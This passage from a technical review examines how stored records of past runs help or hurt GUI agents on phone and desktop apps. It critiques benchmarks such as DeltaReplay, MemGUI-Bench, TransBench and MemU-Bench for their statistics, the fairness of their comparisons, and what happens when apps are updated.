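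DeltaReplay solved nine more tasks than the base agent. The 42 tasks in the first two rows account for seven of that gain, because DeltaReplay solved eight that the base agent failed and failed one that the base agent solved. If memory made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Where memory held only other tasks from the same app, DeltaReplay gained one task. With a weaker model, Qwen3-VL-30B, it gained four in that setting, but the records it used came from the stronger model. These results are little evidence that records of other tasks in an app help with a new one.

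DeltaReplay's lead over GUI-explorer, by contrast, comes mostly from avoiding harm on tasks where the memory was little help. It solved 37 of the 42 tasks in the first two rows, only two more than GUI-explorer, but it solved 29 of the other 74, nine more than GUI-explorer.

In ablations, the system did worse than the base agent when its checks were removed. On the 22 tasks of a known kind but with different values, replaying the record verbatim solved 9.1%, or two tasks. A version that adapted records but had no screen check and could not hand steps to the base agent solved 45.5%, compared with 63.6% for the base agent and 86.4% for the full system. The researchers also tested a version without the screen check and the model that can reject steps on 30 of the 48 tasks for which only other records from the app were available. It solved 20.0%, compared with 43.3% for the base agent and 50.0%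 for the full system.

Claude Fable 5.1 then judged 150 steps without being told how DeltaReplay had chosen them. It rated 19 of the 20 steps with replaced values as correct, but only 20 of the 30 steps borrowed from other tasks. Changing a name or date in a familiar procedure seems much easier than working out which part of another procedure applies.

### SPA-Bench and speed

On 60 Chinese SPA-Bench tasks run on a physical phone, DeltaReplay raised success from 41.7% to 58.3% with Qwen3.8-Flash and from 23.3% to 48.3% with Qwen3-VL-30B. The way the researchers built the memory exaggerates these gains, which look larger than those on AndroidWorld. They filled it with the two base agents' successful runs, including those counted in the base agents' reported scores. So if a task had no record of its own, both base agents had nearly always just failed it.

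There were 33 such tasks, and they account for nine of the ten that Qwen3.8-Flash gained. Results vary between attempts, so the base agent might have solved some of them if it had been given a second try. But most of the gains came from 15 tasks for which memory held an easier version with the same first steps. DeltaReplay solved seven of those 15, while neither base agent had solved any. In the other 18, the number solved rose only from one to three. Both groups consist almost entirely of earlier failures, so the larger gain in the first group suggests that the shared steps helped.

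Replay is fast when the record fits. On AndroidWorld tasks already in memory, DeltaReplay cut the time per step with Qwen3.8-Flash by 57%, from 21.7 to 9.3 seconds. On tasks of the same kind but with different values, it cut the time from 19.5 to 12.6 seconds. Over all 116 tasks, the time fell from 24.8 to 19.7 seconds. Some of this overall drop is noise, since DeltaReplay's time differed from the base agent's by 4.1 seconds even on tasks with no record of the app, where it retrieves nothing.

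DeltaReplay's extra checks had a larger effect on Qwen3-VL-30B's speed because the model was already fast. With this model, DeltaReplay took 11.3 seconds per step, compared with 9.3 for the base agent. On SPA-Bench, DeltaReplay made almost no difference to Qwen3.8-Flash's speed and slowed Qwen3-VL-30B by about two seconds. These times exclude the phone's response time.

### How fair the comparison is

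DeltaReplay retrieves records using the benchmark's own task labels, which real requests don't have. The labels show whether a record belongs to the same task, the same kind of task or another task in the app, and DeltaReplay passes this information to the model that chooses among steps. The methods that use the prompt had to search by similarity, and they always took the closest matches, however poor. When memory held nothing from the app, DeltaReplay was safe because the labels led it to retrieve nothing. The 48 tasks with other records from the app are a better test of its checks, though the labels helped there too.

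A more careful prompt might also have done less harm. The recorded steps in the prompt included each control's old number, but the model had to choose from a newly numbered list, so an old "23" could easily point to the wrong button. The version of GUI-explorer was also an adaptation. It took its notes from the 42 recorded runs instead of exploring the apps itself, and it searched text instead of pictures of controls, so its 47.4% is not a fair score for the original system.

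An LLM, again Qwen3.8-Flash, judged whether each task succeeded. On the 75 of 116 tasks where AndroidWorld's own checks worked, they agreed with the judge in 91.5% of runs. Errors in the other 8.5% could create a false gain only if they favoured one method, and no person checked whether they did. Each method attempted each task only once. On the 26 tasks where DeltaReplay retrieves nothing, it solved one more than the base agent, so a one-task difference within a group is very weak evidence that one method is better.

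The tasks that the memory covers also tend to be easier. The memory contains only kinds of task that the base agent had solved at least once, and the base agent solved 71% of the 42 tasks of those kinds, compared with 36% of the rest. Comparing rows of the table therefore mixes the effect of memory with the difficulty of the tasks. Comparing methods within a row avoids this, although irrelevant records may do more damage on hard tasks than on easy ones.

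### Why irrelevant records matter most in unfamiliar software

When someone starts using an agent in a new application, its memory holds few runs or none. Most early requests will differ from those runs, as in the third row of the table, where adding records to the prompt lowered the score by 14.6 points. Records raised the score by 13.6 points when the task was of the same kind but with other values. If all of a user's requests fell into these two groups, slightly more than half would have to be of a known kind for the records to help on balance. These figures come from small groups, but they suggest that a memory can be harmful for some time before it becomes useful. The model is also less likely to detect a bad record in a new application, because it has too little information about the application to check the record against.

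*DeltaReplay* gives a simple bound on the risk. If the value of a step lies between 0 and 1, the average change from using memory is at least

pg − δ

Here p is the share of steps where the agent accepts a correct match, g is the average gain from those matches, and δ is the share of steps where it accepts a wrong one. The formula assumes the worst case, in which every wrong match loses a full point. If 40% of steps have a correct match and each adds 0.1, the gain is 0.04, so accepting wrong matches on just 5% of steps could cancel it. The agent has to be more selective when its memory covers less, because if only 10% of steps have a correct match, as is more likely in a new application, wrong matches on 1% of steps could be enough to cancel the gain.

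### Learning which records to trust

DeltaReplay's checks are mostly fixed rules. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FocusMem*, train a small network, called a trust gate, to do a similar job. Their agent works on websites and stores each run as a few vectors, as CoMEM does. At every step, the gate compares each retrieved run with the current situation and gives it a score s. The program uses the run only if

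1 / (1 + e^(−s)) > 0.3

The researchers mixed runs from unrelated tasks into the training data and penalised the gate for scoring them highly. The agent's main model stayed the same.

On 200 shopping tasks, the gate raised success from 54.5% to 59.0%, a gain of nine tasks that could be chance. The researchers tested the gate more directly by replacing some or all of the three retrieved runs with irrelevant ones, on 100 tasks from each of two benchmarks. When all three were irrelevant, the agent with the gate scored 9 to 11 points higher than the agent without it. The share of retrieved runs that the gate let through fell from 86% to 35%.

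The gate learned to tell relevant runs from irrelevant ones, but it still accepted about a third of the irrelevant ones. These were also easy cases because, like the irrelevant runs in its training, they came from clearly unrelated tasks. A record from the right app but the wrong menu would be harder to reject. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test such subtle mismatches, or phone and desktop applications.

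### Letting the agent ask for records

An agent can also avoid some bad records by searching its memory only when it needs to. In *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tell the model that it may consult past experience if it needs guidance. When the model writes a special marker in its reasoning, the program searches the memory. They compared this with retrieving once at the start and retrieving at every step, using seven models and four existing memory systems. Their tests included the household game ALFWorld, the simulated shop WebShop and general-knowledge questions. Retrieval on request did best in nearly all the tests.

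Two variants tested whether the timing of retrieval mattered. In one, the model requested records but received nothing, and in the other it received records at random moments. Both did worse than normal retrieval on request. Records at random moments also scored lower than no records at all in 10 of the 12 comparisons. In WebShop, for example, Qwen3-32B with ReasoningBank's lessons scored 59.7% with records on request, 54.6% when its requests returned nothing and 49.9% with records at random moments. Even generally useful advice can apparently hurt performance when the agent doesn't need it.

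Stronger models requested records less often. In ALFWorld, Qwen3-32B made about two requests per task with ReasoningBank, while GPT-5.2 made none, so the records can't have contributed to GPT-5.2's result there. Requests tended to come when a model's prediction of what to write next was less certain.

In unfamiliar software, uncertainty may be a poor signal of when an agent needs help from a record. The agent that looked for slide transitions in the wrong Impress menu guessed sensibly and may not have been uncertain, even though a record could have shown it the right tab. Zhao and colleagues' tests don't cover this problem, because none of them involved finding a hidden function in a real application.

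## Reliability on unfamiliar software

An application can be unfamiliar because the model learned little about it in training, because the memory holds no runs from it, or because it has changed since those runs were recorded. Suppose a company has an agent use its in-house expenses tool. On the first day, neither the model nor the memory contains any information about the tool. After a month of saved runs, only the memory does. If the company then rearranges the menus, some of the saved records become wrong.

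Most studies fill the memory with runs from the same applications they test on, so they measure only whether existing records can make up for what the model doesn't know. MapAgent, for instance, searches only the records of the app it is about to use, so its gains of 10 to 12 points don't show how it would perform on an app without records. The few results on applications without records are discouraging. Retrieval improved Synapse's results by only 0.2 points in new domains, and in *DeltaReplay*, putting records in the prompt lowered success when none of them came from the app being used.

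Researchers rarely check whether the model lacks knowledge of the test applications, many of which are popular programs. A low score without memory doesn't prove that it does, because an agent that has learned where a button is can still misread the screen or miss the click. It would help to ask the model about the application beforehand, as Shi and colleagues did in *GUI Knowledge Bench*, or to test on software released after the model's training ended.

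### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Someone who uses an agent to file weekly expenses needs it to work every time. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that k runs all succeed is p^k. An agent with an 80% success rate would complete three runs in a row only about 51% of the time (0.8³).

That figure assumes that every task is equally hard. If task i has its own success probability p_i, the expected share of N tasks that the agent completes in all k runs is

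R_k = (1/N) Σ p_i^k

The result depends on how the successes are spread over the tasks. The three agents in this table are invented.

| Success on single tasks | Average success | All three runs succeed | At least one of three succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 80% | 51% | 99% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 60% on the other half | 80% | 61% | 97% |
| 100% on four-fifths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

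The agent in the last row is the easiest to work with because its user soon learns which tasks to give it. But a study that runs each task only once would report about 80% for all three agents.

Measuring the difference requires running each task several times. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, an unbiased estimate of its chance of succeeding k times in a row is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. With four successes in five runs and k = 3, four of the ten sets qualify, which gives 40%. Cubing 4/5 gives 51%, but that method overestimates on average when there are so few runs.

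Memory could well change consistency more than it changes the average. Without a record, an agent may guess the right menu on some days and the wrong one on others. A correct record lets it succeed repeatedly, though it can also repeat the same mistake if the record is wrong. For example, if an agent succeeds half the time on every task, and memory raises this to 90% on half the tasks and lowers it to 10% on the others, the average is still 50%. Running each task once would therefore show no effect, but the share of tasks the agent completes three times in a row rises from 12.5% to 36.5%.

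Gupta and colleagues found that relevant past runs made their agent more consistent, but the agent used APIs and never had to find anything on a screen. A similar test of a GUI agent would also have to freeze the memory between runs. Otherwise the second run could draw on the first, and the test would measure learning as well as consistency.

### Retrying failed tasks

Liu and colleagues designed MemGUI-Bench (February 2026) partly to measure how well agents learn from one attempt to the next. They ran 11 phone agents on 128 tasks in 26 apps. If an agent failed a task, the benchmark reset the emulated phone to its starting state and let the agent try again, up to three attempts per task. Agents with long-term memory could keep what they had learned from the failure.

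The main measure, pass@3, is the share of tasks completed in any of the three attempts. An agent that fails twice and then succeeds gets full credit, and one that succeeds at once never has to do the task again. Pass@3 therefore captures a mixture of learning and luck, and it can't show consistency. The other measure, the failure recovery rate, rewards faster recovery:

FRR = (R₂ + R₃/2) / N_f

N_f is the number of tasks the agent failed on the first attempt, and R₂ and R₃ are the numbers it first solved on the second and third attempts.

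Only two of the agents, Agent-S2 and Mobile-Agent-E, had long-term memory. The table compares them with three that did not. All five ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last two columns are calculated from the published success and recovery rates.

| Agent | Long-term memory | First attempt | Within three attempts | First solved on attempt 2 | First solved on attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-S2 | Yes | 27.3% | 49.2% | 12 tasks | 16 tasks |
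| Mobile-Agent-E | Yes | 5.5% | 10.2% | 4 | 2 |
| M3A | No | 32.8% | 47.7% | 9 | 10 |
| T3A | No | 22.7% | 42.2% | 16 | 9 |
| AppAgent | No | 3.1% | 9.4% | 3 | 5 |

Liu and colleagues credit long-term memory with Agent-S2's rise of 21.9 points. They contrast its recovery rate of 21.5% with rates of 0.8% to 4.4% for agents without such memory. But their detailed results show much higher rates for two agents without it, 20.7% for T3A and 16.3% for M3A. T3A gained 19.5 points simply by trying again. In a later test on the same benchmark, *MemGUI-Agent* reports that the model Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, with no memory across sessions, rose from 24.2% to 46.9%, slightly more than Agent-S2. Most of the improvement in pass@3 may therefore come from having more attempts.

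The ablation is better evidence because it compares Agent-S2 with itself on 40 of the tasks. With long-term memory, the agent solved 11 tasks on the first attempt, compared with 7 without it, and 18 within three attempts, compared with 10. The difference within three attempts is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 20 points if we treat the runs as independent, so the result is suggestive but could be due to chance.

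Half of that difference appeared on the first attempt, before the agent had any failure on the same task to learn from. Earlier tasks may have helped, since the benchmark consists of 64 pairs of similar tasks, such as filtering Amazon's running shoes by brand and size, then its handbags by brand and colour. But neither pass@3 nor the recovery rate shows whether practice on one task of a pair helped with the other, because both measure repeats of the same task.

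The other half of the gain appeared on the third attempt. With memory, Agent-S2 solved two more tasks on the second attempt and five more on the third. Without memory, it solved three more on the second and none on the third. The pattern was similar on the full benchmark, where Agent-S2 recovered fewer tasks than T3A on the second attempt and more on the third. Perhaps the agent learns too little from one failure, but these numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion.

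An LLM judged whether each run had succeeded, and its errors also matter more when an agent gets several attempts. When Liu and colleagues checked the version they used against human labels, only 82.5% of the runs it accepted were real successes. Each time the judge correctly rejects a run, the agent tries again, and the judge may wrongly accept the new attempt. Some of the tasks counted as recovered were therefore probably never completed.

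The conditions were also easier than in ordinary use. The second attempt started from the same screen as the first, and the program effectively signaled to the agent that its first attempt had failed. In daily use, the user would have to notice the failure first, and a wrong payment or a deleted file can't always be undone so that the agent can try again.

MemGUI-Bench also mainly tests whether an agent can carry information through one task. Removing M3A's notes on the current run cut its first-attempt success on the 40 tasks from 32.5% to 2.5%. Giving it the full record of the current run raised success on all 128 tasks from 32.8% to 51.6%, more than Agent-S2 achieved in three attempts.

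### When the application changes

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *TransBench*, measured how much apps change between versions. They collected screenshots of 81 Chinese apps, including old and new Android versions of most of them, such as versions 12.0.0 and 13.6.8 of the shopping app Jingdong. About three-quarters of the screenshots showed significant differences.

The researchers classified every element in 20 pairs of old and new screens. Additions made up 30.8% of the total, deletions 14.0%, and unchanged elements 29.6%. Additions can't directly break an old record, since no record refers to them, so excluding them gives a rough picture of what happened to the elements an old run could have used.

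| Change | Share of elements in the old version |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| Layout only | 14% |
| Text or icon only | 3% |
| Layout and text or icon | 20% |
| Deleted | 20% |

If an action path has three taps and an update affects each button independently, all three buttons would still exist afterward about half the time. All three would keep their text and icon about 19% of the time, but they would keep their layout, which a record of screen coordinates depends on, only about 10% of the time. A record that names its buttons should therefore survive an update more often than one that stores their positions.

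These figures are probably too pessimistic for navigation, because a Settings button is likely to change less than the average element on a shopping page, and changes within one app are not independent. Twenty pairs is also a small sample. Still, long paths will tend to break before short ones, and a record can fail even if an update changes only one of its steps.

Finding a named control on the current screen seems to be a much smaller problem. Lu and colleagues gave models a screenshot and an instruction that matched one element, and counted a click as correct if it landed inside that element. The best model, Qwen2.5-VL, scored 88.9% on old versions and 90.3% on new ones. Each of the six models' scores differed by at most 1.5 points between the two sets, although the screens and instructions also differed.

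Training a model called Aria-UI on 5,000 examples from the old versions raised its accuracy on the new versions from 81.4% to 88.4%. General practice at finding controls explains this gain better than knowledge of the old layout does. Accuracy rose just as much on a sample of 271 elements that the new versions had added (from 80.2% to 87.5%), and training on iPhone screens raised accuracy on the new Android versions almost as far, to 87.1%.

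TransBench does not test memory or complete tasks. Every question starts on the right screen, so the model never has to find its way there. If an update moves "Dark Mode" to a different settings page, a model that is excellent at clicking named buttons can still follow the old path to the page where the button used to be.

A direct test would compare four agents on a new version of an application: one without memory, one with records of runs on the previous version, one with those records and a check of each screen, and one with records from the new version. Comparing the first two would show whether outdated records do more harm than good. If about half of the paths still work, as in the three-tap example, the average gain on a working path must at least equal the average loss on a broken one for memory to do no net harm.

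### How much the model's strength matters

A stronger model should need memory less, because it can already use more applications and explores better. Some earlier results fit this. Workflows helped GPT-4 much more than they helped newer models, and GPT-5.2 retrieved no records in ALFWorld.

But a stronger model may also make better use of the memory it has. *MemGUI-Agent* describes an agent that manages its own notes during a task. At each step it summarises older steps, and it can save, change or delete a fact such as a price. The same instructions helped one large model and hurt several others:

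| Model | Tasks | First-attempt success, ordinary history | With self-managed notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 40 | 20.0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40 | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 128 | 23.4% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 128 | 24.2% | 37.5% |

On the smaller 40-task set, the paper reports a rise from 5.0% to 40.0% for the Thinking model. That is hard to reconcile with the model's 24.2% on the full set, so the 13-point gain in the table is a safer estimate. The two small models each solve two or three fewer tasks.

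Training removed the disadvantage. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on nearly 3,000 successful runs by the Thinking model had a first-attempt success rate of 23.4% on the full benchmark with self-managed notes, compared with 9.4% for the untrained model with ordinary history. This is indirect evidence about the use of past runs, since the notes last for only one task, but a model that struggles to manage its own notes may also struggle to decide which parts of a retrieved run apply.

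*MemU-Bench* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent test with leading commercial models. The instructions for its 118 phone tasks leave out details that depend on what the user did earlier. For example, "Modify the meeting time" doesn't identify the meeting or the calendar app. The missing details are in 29 recorded histories of phone use, each 100 to 800 steps long. Each model had to turn the raw history into a memory, find the missing details and then carry out the task.

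The table gives success rates with no history, with a running summary, and with AppMem. AppMem, the researchers' own method, keeps separate entries for each app and joins up activities that the user interrupted.

| Model | No history | Summary | AppMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.7% | 67.0% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.4% | 40.7% | 64.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.8% | 52.5% | 55.1% |

Gains this large are unsurprising when the memory contains information that the instruction lacks. Without memory, the models had to search apps for clues and succeeded in about a fifth of the tasks. AppMem also led to more direct routes. On completed tasks, GPT-5.5's path efficiency (the human's step count divided by the agent's, capped at 1) rose from 0.66 to 0.91. The separate entries helped most when histories were long. With the summary, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 73.2% on shorter histories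 to 57.5% on longer ones, but with AppMem it fell only from 74.7% to 72.3%.

MAI-UI-8B, a small model built for operating GUIs, gained 16.9 points from AppMem, compared with 50.0 for GPT-5.5. Each model wrote and used its own memory, so a weak model was at a disadvantage at both steps. Because each model ran the benchmark only once, these results don't show how consistent any of them is.

MemU-Bench shows that general ability can't replace a fact that exists only in the user's past. It is less clear whether this holds for an application's layout, because a strong agent can often find a menu by looking for it. AppMem stores what the user did, such as which meeting they created, and the test doesn't separately measure whether these records help an agent find functions. The best tests of stored routes used weaker models, such as Qwen3.8-Flash in *DeltaReplay*, so they don't show how much a stored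 route would help the strongest agents.

### Memory compared with training and manuals

*SE-GA* (Jin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested memory and training on the same tasks. Its agent uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a memory that holds recent steps of the current task, general rules such as "log in before accessing restricted pages", and summaries of similar past runs. Training starts with imitating correct actions, followed by reinforcement learning with rewards for the right action and target. The table gives step success on recorded phone tasks.

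| Test | Neither | Memory only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidControl, instructions for each step | 65.5% | 74.3% | 83.0% | 88.6% |
| AndroidControl, overall goal only | 47.0% | 59.7% | 61.4% | 73.8% |
| GUIOdyssey, tasks across several apps | 34.3% | 60.4% | 74.9% | 83.9% |

(In another of the paper's tables, the full system scores 75.8% on the second test.)

Training alone beat memory alone on all three tests, though by only 1.7 points on the test where the agent was given only the overall goal. On that test, memory added almost the same amount before and after training (12.7 and 12.4 points), so the two may have helped in different ways. On GUIOdyssey, memory added 26.1 points to the untrained model but only 9.0 to the trained one, so training seems to have provided much of the same benefit as memory.

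The experimental set-up makes it uncertain how much of the improvement came from memory and how much from training. Some of the training data came from GUIOdyssey, which probably made training look better on that test. The model was also trained with memory in its input, so removing the memory may have made it perform worse than a model trained without memory. Some of the memory's benefit must come from recent steps of the current task, which an agent can keep without storing any past runs. The results are better evidence for using memory and training together than for ranking one above the other.

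The closest comparison between manuals and records of earlier runs is in *AppAgent*, where GPT-4 completed five more of the 45 tasks with a human-written manual than with notes from demonstrations. But many internal tools have no manual of that quality, and help pages written for customers may leave out steps that seem obvious to a person.

These scores don't include the cost of retraining a model after each software redesign. For software that changes every month, that cost could matter more than a lead of a few points.

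### Finding out which part failed

Even a repeated test on a changed application wouldn't show why an agent failed, because a final success rate combines every stage of memory use, from storing an experience to acting on it later. Guo and colleagues, whose survey of agent memory covers 297 memory designs and 82 benchmarks, call for evaluation that follows a memory through all of these stages.

If a task can succeed only with the right record, then

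P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(used correctly, if retrieved)

Two invented agents show the problem.

| Agent | Stored | Retrieved, if stored | Used correctly, if retrieved | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| B | 95% | 55% | 95% | 50% |

Agent A needs more exploration, while agent B needs a better search. Collecting more runs for agent B would help little and might do harm by adding more wrong records that the search could return.

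To find which stage failed, a researcher could check whether the memory store contains a suitable record, then whether the agent retrieved it. Giving the agent a suitable record directly would show whether it can use one. A person would have to decide which records are suitable, but only for the failed tasks.

MemGUI-Bench measures how well an agent retains the facts it must carry through a single task. Its information retention rate is the share of required facts that the agent remembered and used. In one task, the agent had to find cookie ingredients, list them and add up their cost. It failed, but it had retained nine of the ten facts, so it was close to succeeding.

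The benchmark's failure labels are weaker evidence of how well agents know an application. Liu and colleagues attribute 72.3% of failures to agents running out of steps, which could happen because an agent was lost in the menus or because it worked inefficiently. In one case, UI-TARS-1.5-7B had made an audio recording and only had to rename it, but it deleted the old name one letter at a time until it reached the limit. In another failed run, the same model opened Google Calendar when the task required N Calendar. The researchers labelled this a lack of knowledge, and a stored picture of the right icon might have prevented it.

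Outdated records need a separate check, because an agent can store, retrieve and follow a record correctly and still end up on the wrong page. Guo and colleagues recommend tracking where a memory came from and whether it is still valid. For a GUI agent, this could simply mean saving the application's version number with each run. A developer could then see whether failures cluster after an update and, if so, record those paths again before changing the search or the model.
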